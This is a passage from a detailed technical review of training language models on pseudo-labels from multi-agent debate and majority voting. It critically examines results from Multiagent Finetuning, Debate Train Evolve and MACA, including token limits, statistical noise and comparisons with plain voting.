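The system then trains each generator only on its own first-round solutions that match the pseudo-label. For this question, the first and second generators each train on their own solution, and the third gets no training data. If the first tends to multiply the $90 by 1.2 and the second tends to work out the $18 tip and add it, training strengthens each generator's own habit.

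The critics train on the full sequence of answers. The third critic's data gains a corrected answer, which started wrong and ended up matching the pseudo-label. The other two critics' data gains maintained answers, which matched the pseudo-label throughout. Corrected answers get a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and maintained answers get 1 − *w*. A critic trained only on corrected answers could learn to change its answer every time, and one trained only on maintained answers could learn never to change it.

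"Corrected" here means only that the answer changed to match the majority. If two generators had left out the appetizer and the remaining critic had switched from the correct $108 to their answer, the pseudo-label would be $96. The two generators would then train on the wrong answer, and the critic would train on its switch as an example of successful correction.

After fine-tuning, the six updated models debate the questions again to make data for the next iteration. At test time, they also debate each new problem and vote on the answer.

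### Results after one iteration

Subramaniam and colleagues tested the method on simple arithmetic, grade-school word problems (GSM) and MATH. They used 500 problems from each for training and another 500 for testing. In the main experiments, the MATH problems came from the three easiest of its five levels. The base models were GPT-3.5 and three small open models (Phi-3, Mistral and Llama-3).

After one iteration, the trained group scored higher than a majority vote, debate between untrained copies, a single model fine-tuned on majority answers, and STaR, which fine-tunes a model on those of its own solutions that reach the known correct answer. On MATH, the trained group reached 58.8% with Phi-3, against 53.4% for the next best method, debate without training. With Mistral it reached 22.5%, against 18.9% for the single model fine-tuned on majority answers.

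Neither lead is convincing by itself. With 500 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the difference between two accuracies has a standard error closer to three. Every method was tested on the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem could reduce that error. The trained group also came out ahead with other base models and on other problems, which is better evidence than any single figure.

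The debating group's lead over STaR is the most striking of the comparisons, because STaR uses an answer key to choose its training data and the group has none. The result does not show that pseudo-labels are better than correct answers, since the group also has six specialised models that debate and vote, which could outweigh some errors in the labels.

Another experiment by Subramaniam and colleagues helps to separate these effects. They fine-tuned one model and tested it both alone and in a debate between copies of itself. The debating copies did better than the single model, and the full group of specialised models did better still. Part of the reported accuracy therefore comes from debate at test time, which has to be run again for every question. DebateGPT tried to avoid this by training one model to answer alone, but Multiagent Finetuning still needs the debate and also requires training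 several models. Subramaniam and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and suggest that the models might share some of their parameters, or that a further round of training could distil the whole debate into one model. Until someone tests such a distilled model, the reported gain applies only to the group of models.

### Five iterations

Subramaniam and colleagues ran the method for five iterations with Phi-3 and Mistral on MATH. Phi-3's accuracy rose from 58.8% after the first iteration to 66.0% after the fifth, and Mistral's rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. A single fine-tuned model was most accurate after one iteration and then got worse.

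The paper's abstract says that the method can improve a system over "many more rounds" of fine-tuning than training a single model can. Five rounds is many more than one in relative terms, but it is still a short run. The total rise is a little over twice its standard error for each model, so it is probably real. The average rise per iteration, 1.8 points for Phi-3 and 1.4 for Mistral, is less than the standard error of one measurement. With so few test problems, steady progress would be hard to tell from a jump in the second and third iterations followed by a plateau. Five iterations also give little evidence about what would happen by the tenth or fiftieth. Label-free reinforcement learning runs, which make many more updates, sometimes collapse after a long period of improvement.

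The result is also limited because it comes from easier problems, where the majority answer is more often right. This makes the pseudo-labels more reliable and favors self-training. In an appendix, Subramaniam and colleagues report that the method also helps on a sample from all five levels of MATH, so the effect isn't confined to easy problems. Even so, the Mistral group ends at only 28.2% accuracy on the easier levels, which is far too low to disregard errors in the majority answer.

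### Why a single model might stop improving

Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the difference between the two curves to diversity. A model trained repeatedly on its own most common answers produces a narrower range of responses, so copies of it exchange less new information when they debate.

Voting also loses its value as the agents' answers become more alike. If three agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote raises accuracy by almost five percentage points when their errors are independent, but not at all when they always give the same answer. The pseudo-label is then the answer any one of them would have given. The outputs of the models that Song and colleagues trained similarly became less varied, even without debate.

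The theory of debate supports part of this account. *Multi-LLM Debate* proves that when the models have similar abilities or give similar responses, the debate can converge to the majority opinion. More discussion then can't correct a majority that is wrong at the start. Separate training data is meant to keep the models from becoming too similar.

To check that the copies become more different from one another, Subramaniam and colleagues measured how improbable some critics' responses were according to another critic. They used the standard measure, negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable text. It rose over successive iterations for the separately trained critics, whereas responses from copies of the single fine-tuned model became less varied.

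That measure can mislead, because two models can assign low probability to each other's text when they phrase things differently, even if they make the same mathematical errors. Subramaniam and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the responses' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content), how often the agents agreed on the final answer, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions. The separately trained models were more varied on these measures as well.

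So diversity and accuracy both rose in the group and both fell in the single model. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the group also has three generators and three trained critics, while the other system is a single model with one role. Diversity is also useful only if it affects which problems the agents get wrong. Three models that solve the bill by different routes but all leave out the appetizer will still vote for $96. A more direct test would compare groups that have the same number of models and the same amount of training but differ in how often their agents make the same error.

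The second round of training in ACC-Debate suggests that loss of diversity, or at least something other than bad labels, can end improvement. Estornell and colleagues had correct answers at every stage, so their models never trained towards a mistaken majority. The second round still lowered accuracy in six of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of those drops were tiny, but on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Gemma-2 fell from 51.3% to 47.5%. Mistral improved on all five benchmarks. Estornell and colleagues recommend keeping a held-out set of tasks to detect when further training does harm, which again requires labelled questions.

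### Unseen problems

A group of models could improve on MATH by learning habits specific to that dataset, such as how to format an answer. To test for this, Subramaniam and colleagues trained Mistral agents on MATH and tested them on GSM word problems, which they had not seen. The agents did better than the comparison methods, even though those had trained on GSM itself. Formatting habits from MATH are unlikely to explain all of this advantage.

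Both collections, however, consist of maths problems with short answers, and GSM is the easier of the two. The agents had to transfer their skill at arithmetic and at checking one another's working, but they didn't need to reason about a different kind of subject. In the appendix, agents trained and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic and professional subjects, also improved. This shows that the procedure can work outside mathematics, but not that what the agents learn in mathematics carries over to other subjects.

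## Rewarding models for matching the debate's outcome

Reinforcement learning and preference training, unlike supervised fine-tuning, teach a model by contrasting responses that match the debate's answer with those that don't. Srivastava and colleagues did this with GRPO in Debate, Train, Evolve. Samanta and colleagues compared four training methods in their system, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA).

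### A reward for matching the consensus

Srivastava and colleagues trained six open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer alone. Their debate prompt, called Reflect-Critique-Refine, has each copy of a model find errors in all the solutions and then defend its answer, correct it or explain why a peer is right. They also describe a rule that a changed answer needs a new step of reasoning, but the prompt printed in the paper leaves it out.

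It still improved the debates. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered and harder grade-school word problems, the rate at which copies gave in to a peer's wrong answer fell from 0.28 to 0.13, and accuracy after debate rose by an average of 3.7 points. The rise was 1.9 points on GSM8K, the standard grade-school set, and 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge, which tests school science.

In full, the reward for matching the consensus is

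reward = 2 × match + 0.5 × layout + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

Match is 1 if the response gives the debate's answer and 0 otherwise, layout is a score for formatting, and length is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Suppose the debate about the restaurant bill settled on $108. A well-formatted response that ends in $108 gets a reward of 2.80 if it is 60 tokens long and 2.57 if it is 240. A response that ends in $96 gets at most 1, so being short never makes up for giving a different answer from the debate's.

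GRPO, as Srivastava and colleagues use it, also divides the difference between each response's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. If all eight responses to a question match the consensus and follow the format, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division makes those small differences count as much as large ones. With the reward described above, the model therefore learns mostly to be brief on easy questions. However, an appendix lists a different reward, which gives half a point each for layout, a numeric answer and correct tags, and nothing for brevity.

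Questions the copies agreed on immediately were still useful. Three Qwen models gained an average of 4.4 points more on GSM-Plus when trained on all the debates than when trained only on those with some disagreement, although the full set was also larger.

### What one round of training achieved

The table shows percentage accuracy on the two sets of word problems. The vote combines three independent answers from the untrained model, and the trained model answers once.

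| Model | GSM8K: untrained | GSM8K: vote | GSM8K: trained | GSM-Plus: untrained | GSM-Plus: vote | GSM-Plus: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 62.8 | 75.8 | 73.1 | 42.0 | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen 3B | 84.1 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 61.8 | 64.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 90.7 | 92.2 | 88.3 | 68.6 | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 92.8 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3B | 72.6 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 45.7 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
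| Llama 8B | 81.7 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 55.6 | 60.9 | 66.2 |

The average gain over the untrained model was 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, 4.6 on MATH, and a little over 3 on each of GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Every trained model beat the vote of three with a single answer on GSM-Plus, but only Llama 8B did on GSM8K. A model can do this without gaining new ability, because one that has learned to give its most common answer can match a much larger vote. The experiment compared the trained models only with untrained models and with debate without training, so it can't show what the same training on plain votes would have achieved.

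The reported gains also depend heavily on the choice of settings. For GSM8K, GSM-Plus and ARC-Challenge, Srivastava and colleagues tried six combinations of run length and sampling temperature for each model. Of the 18 headline scores on these benchmarks, 15 are the best of the six results, and two are higher than any of the six. For example, Qwen 14B has a headline score of 78.9% on GSM-Plus, but its best score in the detailed results is 75.9%.

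No single setting does as well. The longest runs at the lower temperature raise accuracy on GSM-Plus by an average of 7.2 points, but on GSM8K they reduce Llama 8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 0.15% and Llama 3B's from 72.6% to 3.3%. Runs half as long at that temperature don't collapse on either dataset, and gain an average of 5.6 points on GSM-Plus and 0.6 on GSM8K. Without an answer key, a developer would have trouble telling which of these runs to keep.

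The large gains on GSM-Plus may also be partly due to training on questions like those in the test. The training pool contains 10,552 GSM-Plus problems, exactly eight for each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. If these are eight variations on each question, the models trained on problems very similar to the GSM8K test questions, and perhaps on the GSM-Plus test problems themselves, though without the answers. That would help to explain why Qwen 7B lost 2.4 points on GSM8K after training on GSM8K's training questions but gained 1.1 after training on GSM-Plus.

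Improvement on other subjects is better evidence that the models learned something general. After training on GSM8K, the models gained an average of 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge, and five of the six improved on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, lost 2.2 points on that test.

### A second round

The method's promise of self-evolution depends on whether a trained model improves again when it returns to the debate. Srivastava and colleagues' detailed results include second-round scores for four models on GSM8K and GSM-Plus. The best second-round score was lower than the first-round score in seven of the eight cases and equal to it in the other. The second round used fewer settings and shorter runs, so it had less chance of producing a high score, but these figures give no evidence that a second cycle of debate helps.

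Averaged over runs, models with at least 7 billion parameters ended 0.92 points below their earlier best, and smaller models ended 1.6 points below. Srivastava and colleagues call this decline catastrophic forgetting and link it to how much the model's probabilities change from one round to the next. For Qwen 1.5B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive versions was 0.37 at a sampling temperature of 1.0, 0.19 at 0.4, and 0.11 at 0. The team therefore lowered the temperature in later rounds for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

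Lowering the temperature doesn't always prevent a drop in accuracy. Llama 3B scored 45.7% on GSM-Plus before any training. After a second round of 5,000 steps, it scored 23.0% at a temperature of 0.8 and 25.1% at 0.2. With only 2,000 steps at 0.2, it scored 52.4%.

### Learning from the losing side

In the restaurant debate, Samanta and colleagues would put the two solutions that reach $108 in a majority set and the one that reaches $96 in a minority set. Of their four methods, only DPO and KTO train on the minority solution itself.

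For one of the two pairs that DPO forms from this debate, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*π*(*y*⁺)/*π*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*π*(*y*⁻)/*π*₀(*y*⁻))])

Here *y*⁺ is a $108 solution and *y*⁻ is the $96 solution. The term *π*(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives to a complete solution *y*, and *π*₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant *β*, which is 0.1 in the main experiments, controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

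Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training makes the $108 solution twice as probable as before and the $96 solution a tenth as probable, the bracketed term becomes 0.693 + 2.303 = 2.996. Multiplying by *β* gives 0.30, σ(0.30) is 0.574, and the loss is 0.555. As the gap widens, the pair influences training less, so pairs that the model hasn't yet separated have relatively more influence.

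The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it would also be 0.555 if the $108 solution kept its original probability and the $96 solution became a twentieth as probable. Training was closer to this second case. Samanta and colleagues found that it mainly made minority solutions much less probable, while majority solutions kept about the same probability or gained slightly.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) compares each solution's probability only with its original value. The loss is −log σ(*β* × log ratio) for a majority solution and −log σ(−*β* × log ratio) for a minority one. With the figures above, the loss is 0.66 for the $108 solution and 0.58 for the $96 solution. Majority and minority solutions have separate weights so that the more numerous majority solutions don't dominate. Because KTO doesn't need to pair a majority solution with a minority one, even a unanimous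 debate can contribute to training.

All these methods depend on the vote, and a vote among three copies of a weak model may not produce a majority. When Qwen 2B debated GSM8K problems before training, the three copies gave three different answers to 45.6% of questions and the same answer to only 13.4%. The system breaks ties at random, so the "majority" solution to many questions is arbitrary. Sorting solutions by the vote still favours correct ones overall. In a sample of 742 problems across several models, majority solutions were right 68.0% of the time and minority solutions 28.1%. Sorting by the model's own confidence gave a much smaller difference, 51.5% against 33.2%.

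### Gains from MACA, and the comparison with correct answers

Samanta and colleagues tested Qwen 2B, Llama 3B, Phi 4B and Llama 8B on 500 questions from each dataset and averaged most results over three runs. They count the initial answers as the first round of debate and the revisions as the second.

Llama 8B improved most on MATH. The accuracy of its debates rose from 32.8% to 59.7% with DPO, and its accuracy when answering alone doubled from 22.9% to 46.0%. KTO raised debate accuracy to 53.9% and GRPO to 45.9%, while supervised fine-tuning reached only 34.1%. On GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning lowered the same model's accuracy when answering alone from 57.9% to 42.1%. KTO tended to work best on the two smaller models and DPO on Llama 8B, while Phi 4B often did best with GRPO.

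Srivastava and colleagues found instead that GRPO improved models more than DPO did. On GSM-Plus, GRPO raised Qwen 3B's score from 61.8% to 69.5%, while DPO raised it to 64.3%. The differences were similar for Qwen 1.5B and 7B. The two projects used different models, reward formulas, amounts of data and response limits, so neither result shows which method is generally better for training on debates.

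To test how much errors in the majority vote reduced accuracy, Samanta and colleagues repeated the training with known correct answers in place of the majority answers. After DPO, Llama 8B's debates scored 61.8% on MATH when trained with the correct answers and 60.8% when trained with the vote. On GSM8K, they scored 81.6% with the correct answers and 83.0% with the vote. Across models and methods, training with the vote worked about as well as training with the correct answers.

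Some of these comparisons favour the vote so strongly that the training on correct answers looks unreliable. With KTO, Llama 3B answering alone scored 39.2% on MATH after training on votes but only 12.5% after training on the answer key, less than half its untrained score. Correct labels shouldn't be that harmful, so the answer-key run probably failed for some other reason. Overall, the two kinds of training produce similar results, perhaps because errors in the vote do little damage, or perhaps because training mostly teaches something that hardly depends on whether the answer is correct, such as finishing a solution in the allowed space.

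Repeating the cycle helped only slightly, and the first iteration produced more than nine tenths of the total improvement. Averaged over the four models on MATH and GSM8K, debate accuracy was 52.0% before training, 64.1% after one iteration, 64.4% after two and 65.2% after three. Samanta and colleagues point out that the second or third iteration gave the best result in 23 of 24 comparisons, but some of that is due to selection, since the better of two later scores would often beat the first by chance.

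### Answers cut off at 256 tokens

Samanta and colleagues capped every response at 256 tokens and quantized the models to 4 bits so that debate training would fit on limited hardware. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. They also counted an answer only if the model put it inside a specific formatting command. A model that reached the token limit before answering, or wrote "The answer is A" in plain text, scored zero for that question even if its reasoning was right.

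The limit severely affected the untrained models, cutting off 82.8% of Qwen 2B's responses on MATH. Training on the vote favours responses that finish, because an unfinished one has no answer to count. This training can therefore raise accuracy without improving the mathematics. The next table shows the results when Samanta and colleagues doubled the limit at test time. The trained models had learned from debates under the original limit on MATH, GSM8K and MathQA (a multiple-choice maths test).

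| Model and test | Untrained, 256 tokens | Trained, 256 tokens | Untrained, 512 tokens | Trained, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, MATH | 10.4 | 22.6 | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen 2B, GSM8K | 27.0 | 54.8 | 47.4 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 2B, MathQA | 7.4 | 28.8 | 18.8 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 32.0 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3B, MathQA | 24.6 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 54.2 |

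On MATH, raising either untrained model's token limit by 256 improved its accuracy more than training did. For Llama 3B, the longer limit reduced the benefit of training from 21.2 to 6.4 points on MATH and eliminated it on GSM8K. For Qwen 2B, the benefit stayed large on all three tests.

Samanta and colleagues anticipated the objection and also tested some models without quantization and with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off no responses. Qwen 2B's accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 50.8% to 75.5%, a gain of 24.7 points compared with 26.8 under the original conditions. Llama 3B's accuracy on MathQA rose from 45.1% to 60.9%, almost as much as before. On MATH, Qwen 2B's gain shrank from 15.2 points to 6.2. The trained models also wrote responses 22–36% shorter. Samanta and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to a mismatch between training on short responses and testing on long ones.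 They expect that training on full-length debates would work better, but they didn't test this.

Quantization had little effect on the gains. With the 2,048-token limit, the three gains were 22.4, 15.0 and 6.3 points for quantized models, and 24.7, 15.8 and 6.2 points at full precision. Trained models also kept their advantage in separate tests with up to 50 sampled answers per question.

To control for formatting, Samanta and colleagues rescored the answers with a more lenient program that accepts plain phrases such as "The answer is A". Qwen 2B had gained 59.6 points on CommonsenseQA under the strict rule. Better formatting accounted for 38.2 of those points, leaving a gain of 21.4. The remaining gain was 16.2 points for the same model on MathQA, and 14.0 for Llama 3B. These gains are substantial, but they still include the effect of finishing more often, because a lenient program can't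 recover an answer that the model had no room to write.

Another analysis attributes 69–100% of the improvement to better reasoning and the rest to finishing more responses, a split that is hard to accept. It attributes none of Qwen 2B's gain on MATH to finishing more responses, although most of the untrained model's responses were incomplete and a higher token limit alone tripled its accuracy. For Llama 3B on MATH, it attributes 0.2 points to finishing, although the higher limit added nearly 29. The tests with more tokens give a better estimate because they let the untrained model finish. They indicate a real improvement in accuracy, often smaller than the headline figures and largest for the weakest model.

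### Science scores below the level of guessing

MACA's abstract presents a 16.3-point gain on GPQA as strong generalization to an unseen subject. Qwen 2B rose from 0.5% to 16.8%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The untrained model scored near zero because it almost never gave an answer the scoring program could read. After training, its score is about what it would get by guessing on two thirds of the questions and failing to answer the rest.

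Even with longer responses of 512 tokens, Qwen 2B and Llama 3B both reached only 23.7% after training, slightly below the level of guessing. Qwen 2B still gains 11.7 points under the lenient scoring program, but that gain could also come from giving more answers. Srivastava and colleagues report more ordinary GPQA scores for their smallest model, 19.4% before training and 20.1% after, but these are also no better than chance. Their Llama 8B rose from 27.5% to 34.1%, so a model that starts with some relevant knowledge may be able to improve in science.

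Other tests give better evidence that MACA's training transfers. On SVAMP, a set of reworded arithmetic problems with no answer options to guess from, Qwen 2B's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 73.7% with the 512-token limit. On CommonsenseQA, its accuracy rose from 42.6% to 64.0% when scored by the lenient program. Both scores are well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

Samanta and colleagues also cite a 10-point gain by Llama 3B on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. That test has only 40 questions, so Llama answered four more correctly. Under the 256-token limit, Qwen 2B solved none of the questions before or after training. The researchers acknowledge that a vote can't help a model that produces no correct solutions.

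### Whether debate or the training method made the difference

To test whether MACA's gains require debate or would come from training on any kind of agreement, Samanta and colleagues trained models on single-round votes, in which no copy sees another's answer. They did this with GRPO, as in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), and with DPO, as in self-consistency preference optimization (ScPO). The table gives the accuracy of one model answering alone, averaged over three runs after training.

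| Model and test | Untrained | Single-round vote, GRPO | Single-round vote, DPO | Debate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, MATH | 9.4 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 40.2 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Phi 4B, MATH | 39.8 | 45.9 | 39.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 36.0 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 2B, GSM8K | 26.4 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 72.8 | 50.5 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Phi 4B, GSM8K | 76.4 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
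| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 67.8 | 54.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

GRPO on single-round votes did slightly better than debate on Qwen 2B, though by less than the variation between runs. It was less reliable elsewhere, and on GSM8K it made both Llama models much worse. But it differs from MACA's DPO in both the training method and the source of the labels, so the result can't be credited to debate.

Comparing DPO on debate outcomes with DPO on single-round votes removes that problem. The debate version did better in all eight cases, by an average of 10.9 points on MATH and 4.2 on GSM8K. This is MACA's best evidence that debate adds something to voting. DPO on debate outcomes took 0.73–1.68 hours of GPU time per model, compared with 0.075–0.58 for DPO on single-round votes and 2.2–7.7 for GRPO.

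It is less clear what debate adds. The debate version takes its labels from a later vote, trains on solutions that copies wrote after reading other solutions, and includes those other solutions in the prompt. More accurate labels probably don't explain such a large difference, because even an answer key barely improved on the debate's vote. Before training, discussion also did little to raise the average accuracy of individual copies, except with Qwen 2B. The average for Llama 3B's copies fell from 57.3% to 49.2% on GSM8K after they read one another's work. This fits Choi and colleagues' theory that discussion doesn't, on average, move copies towards the truth.

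Including the peers' solutions in the prompt doesn't explain the difference either, at least for a model that answers alone. Across the four models and two datasets, first-round accuracy averaged 51.5% after training with those solutions and 51.9% without them. Training with them did help in debate, raising the copies' final accuracy from 55.3% to 57.6%.

The advantage therefore most plausibly comes from the solutions written in the second round. A copy that has just read two attempts at a problem may write a shorter and more complete one, which helps most when solutions must fit into 256 tokens. Researchers could test this directly by training on the second-round solutions but sorting them by the first-round vote, then repeating the comparison with a longer token limit. If the advantage disappeared with the longer limit, debate would have helped mainly by making solutions fit within 256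 tokens.

### Larger models and later work

Neither project trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Srivastava and colleagues trained four Qwen models, and the larger ones gained less on MATH. The gains were 7.1, 5.7, 4.1 and 3.9 points, in order of size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. In MACA, the largest model gained the most on MATH, but the 256-token limit makes it hard to attribute that to size.

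Several projects from 2026 extend debate training, but they again rely on known correct answers or separate teacher models. In *AgentArk* (2026), a more capable model selects up to three varied debate solutions that reach the known answer, and a single model trains on their reasoning. *Learning from Self-Debate* prepares a model for debate with rewards based on checking its answers. In *MAD-OPD* (2026), two teacher models debate, and their combined word-by-word predictions train a 4-billion-parameter student. This method extends debate training to writing code and using software tools, where final answers are harder to count, but it is distillation rather than self-improvement.

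Research on training without labels has continued with simpler forms of agreement than debate. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) compares its method with six other label-free methods, including TTRL and ScPO, none of which uses debate.

When every debater is rewarded for the same answer, a critic can earn full reward by copying a group that was already right. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) train three generators and three critics from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. To discourage this copying, they subtract twice the generators' average accuracy from each critic's reward. Apart from a small adjustment for length, a critic that answers correctly scores +2 if all three generators were wrong and 0 if all three were right. A critic that answers wrongly when all three were right scores −2.

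This reward needs an answer key to determine when the generators are wrong. Even with the key, average accuracy on five maths tests rose only from 39.9% to 41.9%. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model and used ordinary reinforcement learning on a much larger set of problems, reached 44.3%.

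## Tests of agreement against plain voting and over long training runs

Most of the evidence on whether debate improves on plain voting comes from experiments that involve no training. Researchers have models answer the same questions by debate and by vote, then compare the final answers. The result depends heavily on how many responses each method is allowed. If three copies of a model each answer once and revise twice, they produce nine responses, so a fair comparison is a vote over nine independent answers.

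### Debate and voting at equal cost

Du and colleagues compared their three-copy debates with a vote over three answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 with the same prompt. They used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions instead of 100, and took the vote over as many responses as the debate used. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

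| Responses per question | Majority vote | Debate among three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 (a single answer) | – |
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

With six responses, the vote leads debate by 2.1 points, which could be chance. With nine, it leads by 5.2 points, almost four times the standard error of the difference. The gap grew because three more independent answers improved the vote, while a second round of discussion didn't improve the debate. Counting responses also understates how much computation debate uses, because each copy has to read the others' solutions before it revises its own.

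Choi and colleagues found that voting scored higher on average than debate while using fewer responses. Five copies of Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from seven benchmarks, which ranged from arithmetic and medicine to guessing which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The vote counted only the five first answers, whereas debate with two rounds of discussion took 15 responses. The vote averaged 76.9% with Qwen and 72.4% with Llama, against 73.8% and 69.9% for the best form of debate. When arithmetic is excluded, the vote still leads by 2.3 points with Llama, but with Qwen it scores 73.2% against 73.4% for the same form of debate. Choi and colleagues report that voting also accounted for most of the gain with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

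Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared more methods, using GPT-3.5 on seven tests. Three were medical, and the others covered everyday reasoning, trick arithmetic, graduate-level science and chess. The researchers tried many settings for each method and listed its best score on each test. These average 52.0% for the debate method of Du and colleagues, 52.1% for a majority vote and 52.3% for a single answer. Medprompt, which combines several answers to shuffled versions of a question without discussion, averages 53.9%.

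Picking the best setting after seeing the scores raises every method's score, so Smit and colleagues also chose the settings for each test from results on similar tests. On the medical tests, voting and Medprompt then did best. On the non-medical tests, a single answer beat everything except voting and Multi-Persona, a form of debate that had come last on the medical tests. Debate was more sensitive to its settings than the other methods, and settings that worked well for one subject did not reliably work for another, which is a serious drawback for training without labels.

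### Right answers lost in discussion

Revisions can add nothing, or they can replace right answers with wrong ones. The clearest case is Qwen's arithmetic in the experiments of Choi and colleagues. A vote over the first answers was right 99% of the time. When every copy read all the others' answers, the group was right 76% of the time after two rounds of discussion and 67% after three, both below the 81.4% that one copy achieves alone. If the debates started from the same answers as the vote, discussion overturned a correct majority on at least 23% of questions. This is worse than the martingale argument predicts, because under that argument discussion leaves each copy's expected accuracy unchanged. Llama did not show the same decline, but its debates still scored below the 89% achieved by its vote. They scored between 82% and 85% on arithmetic when the copies read one another's answers directly,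 and between 73% and 77% when a central agent combined the answers in each round.

Models can also change right answers to wrong ones when reviewing their own work without peers. When Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to review its answers twice, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

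Earlier work had reported large gains from self-correction, but it used the answer key to stop the model from revising once it was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Guessing could explain most of the gain on CommonsenseQA, which has five options. A model that learns its answer is wrong can try another, and two blind guesses among the remaining four would add about 12 of the 14 points gained.

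Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, revise far less. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B in its thinking mode changed 2.2–6.1% of its answers, compared with 42–90% for ordinary models of about the same size. In one of its experiments, debate reached 90% accuracy where a single copy reached 85%, but it used 14.6 times as many tokens, enough for a vote over 14 separate answers. The share of questions that at least one copy got right fell from 93% to 91% during the debate, but rose to 94% when the copies revised alone. These changes are small, but they suggest that debate can eliminate some correct minority answers even when it improves the group's answer.

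If copies of a reasoning model rarely change their answers during debate, the resulting pseudo-label will nearly always match the result of a plain vote, and debate will have less effect, good or bad. Most of the comparisons above used models from 2023 and 2024, so they probably overstate how much debate helps or harms current systems.

### When discussion helped

Debate usually beats a single answer. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found this for the method of Du and colleagues on most of its datasets and models, though a single answer is a weak baseline for a method that uses several times as much compute. Variants that instruct one copy to disagree did worse, sometimes falling below the single answer. Smit and colleagues found the same with Multi-Persona, in which a "devil" contradicts the first agent even when that agent is right. These models were only prompted to disagree, so the results are weak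 evidence about critics that learn from a judge's verdict.

As a remedy, Smit and colleagues stated in the prompt how much the agents should agree with one another. When they tuned this level of agreement, debate could beat every method they tested that didn't use discussion. This is their best result for debate, though it again depends on finding the right setting.

Mixing different models is the other promising change. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) recommends in its full title that researchers "embrace model heterogeneity", or build groups from different models. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested pairs of different models on tasks such as finding errors. They argue that debaters who compete can win with misleading messages, while debaters who seek consensus drop useful disagreements too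 early. Their protocol asks for truthful, informative messages and rewards neither winning nor agreeing. It consistently beat earlier debate protocols.

Different models can bring different knowledge to a debate, which copies of a single model cannot. But if a model trains on the outcome of such a debate, some of its gains may be distillation from the other models.

The poor results for debate also come from a narrow range of designs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that in most of them, every agent reads every other agent's full text and then the agents vote. Researchers adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others.

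### Why a tie leaves the training question open

Two sets of pseudo-labels can be equally accurate and still have different effects on a model trained on them. Suppose a model reliably solves 80 of 100 questions. A vote might label those 80 correctly, along with 5 of the remaining 20. A debate might label 75 of the 80 correctly, and 10 of the other 20. Both score 85%, but the debate's labels contain twice as many corrections to the model's usual mistakes, along with five new errors on questions it could already answer. Which set is better for training depends on whether the corrections improve the model's answers to other questions and whether the errors worsen them, which accuracy at answering time doesn't measure.

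Training can also use the text of the debate. MACA compared this directly with training on single-round votes, and debate did better, though perhaps because the revised solutions were shorter rather than because the labels were better. The computation that debate requires also matters less if developers run debates only during training.

Many label-free methods use the strength of agreement to decide which labels to trust, and discussion makes agreement less reliable in a way that accuracy scores don't capture. Five matching answers are good evidence when the copies worked independently, but weaker evidence when they have read one another's work, because one persuasive solution may have produced them all. A developer who filters debate labels by agreement should probably measure agreement before the discussion starts.

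### Rewarding the most common answer

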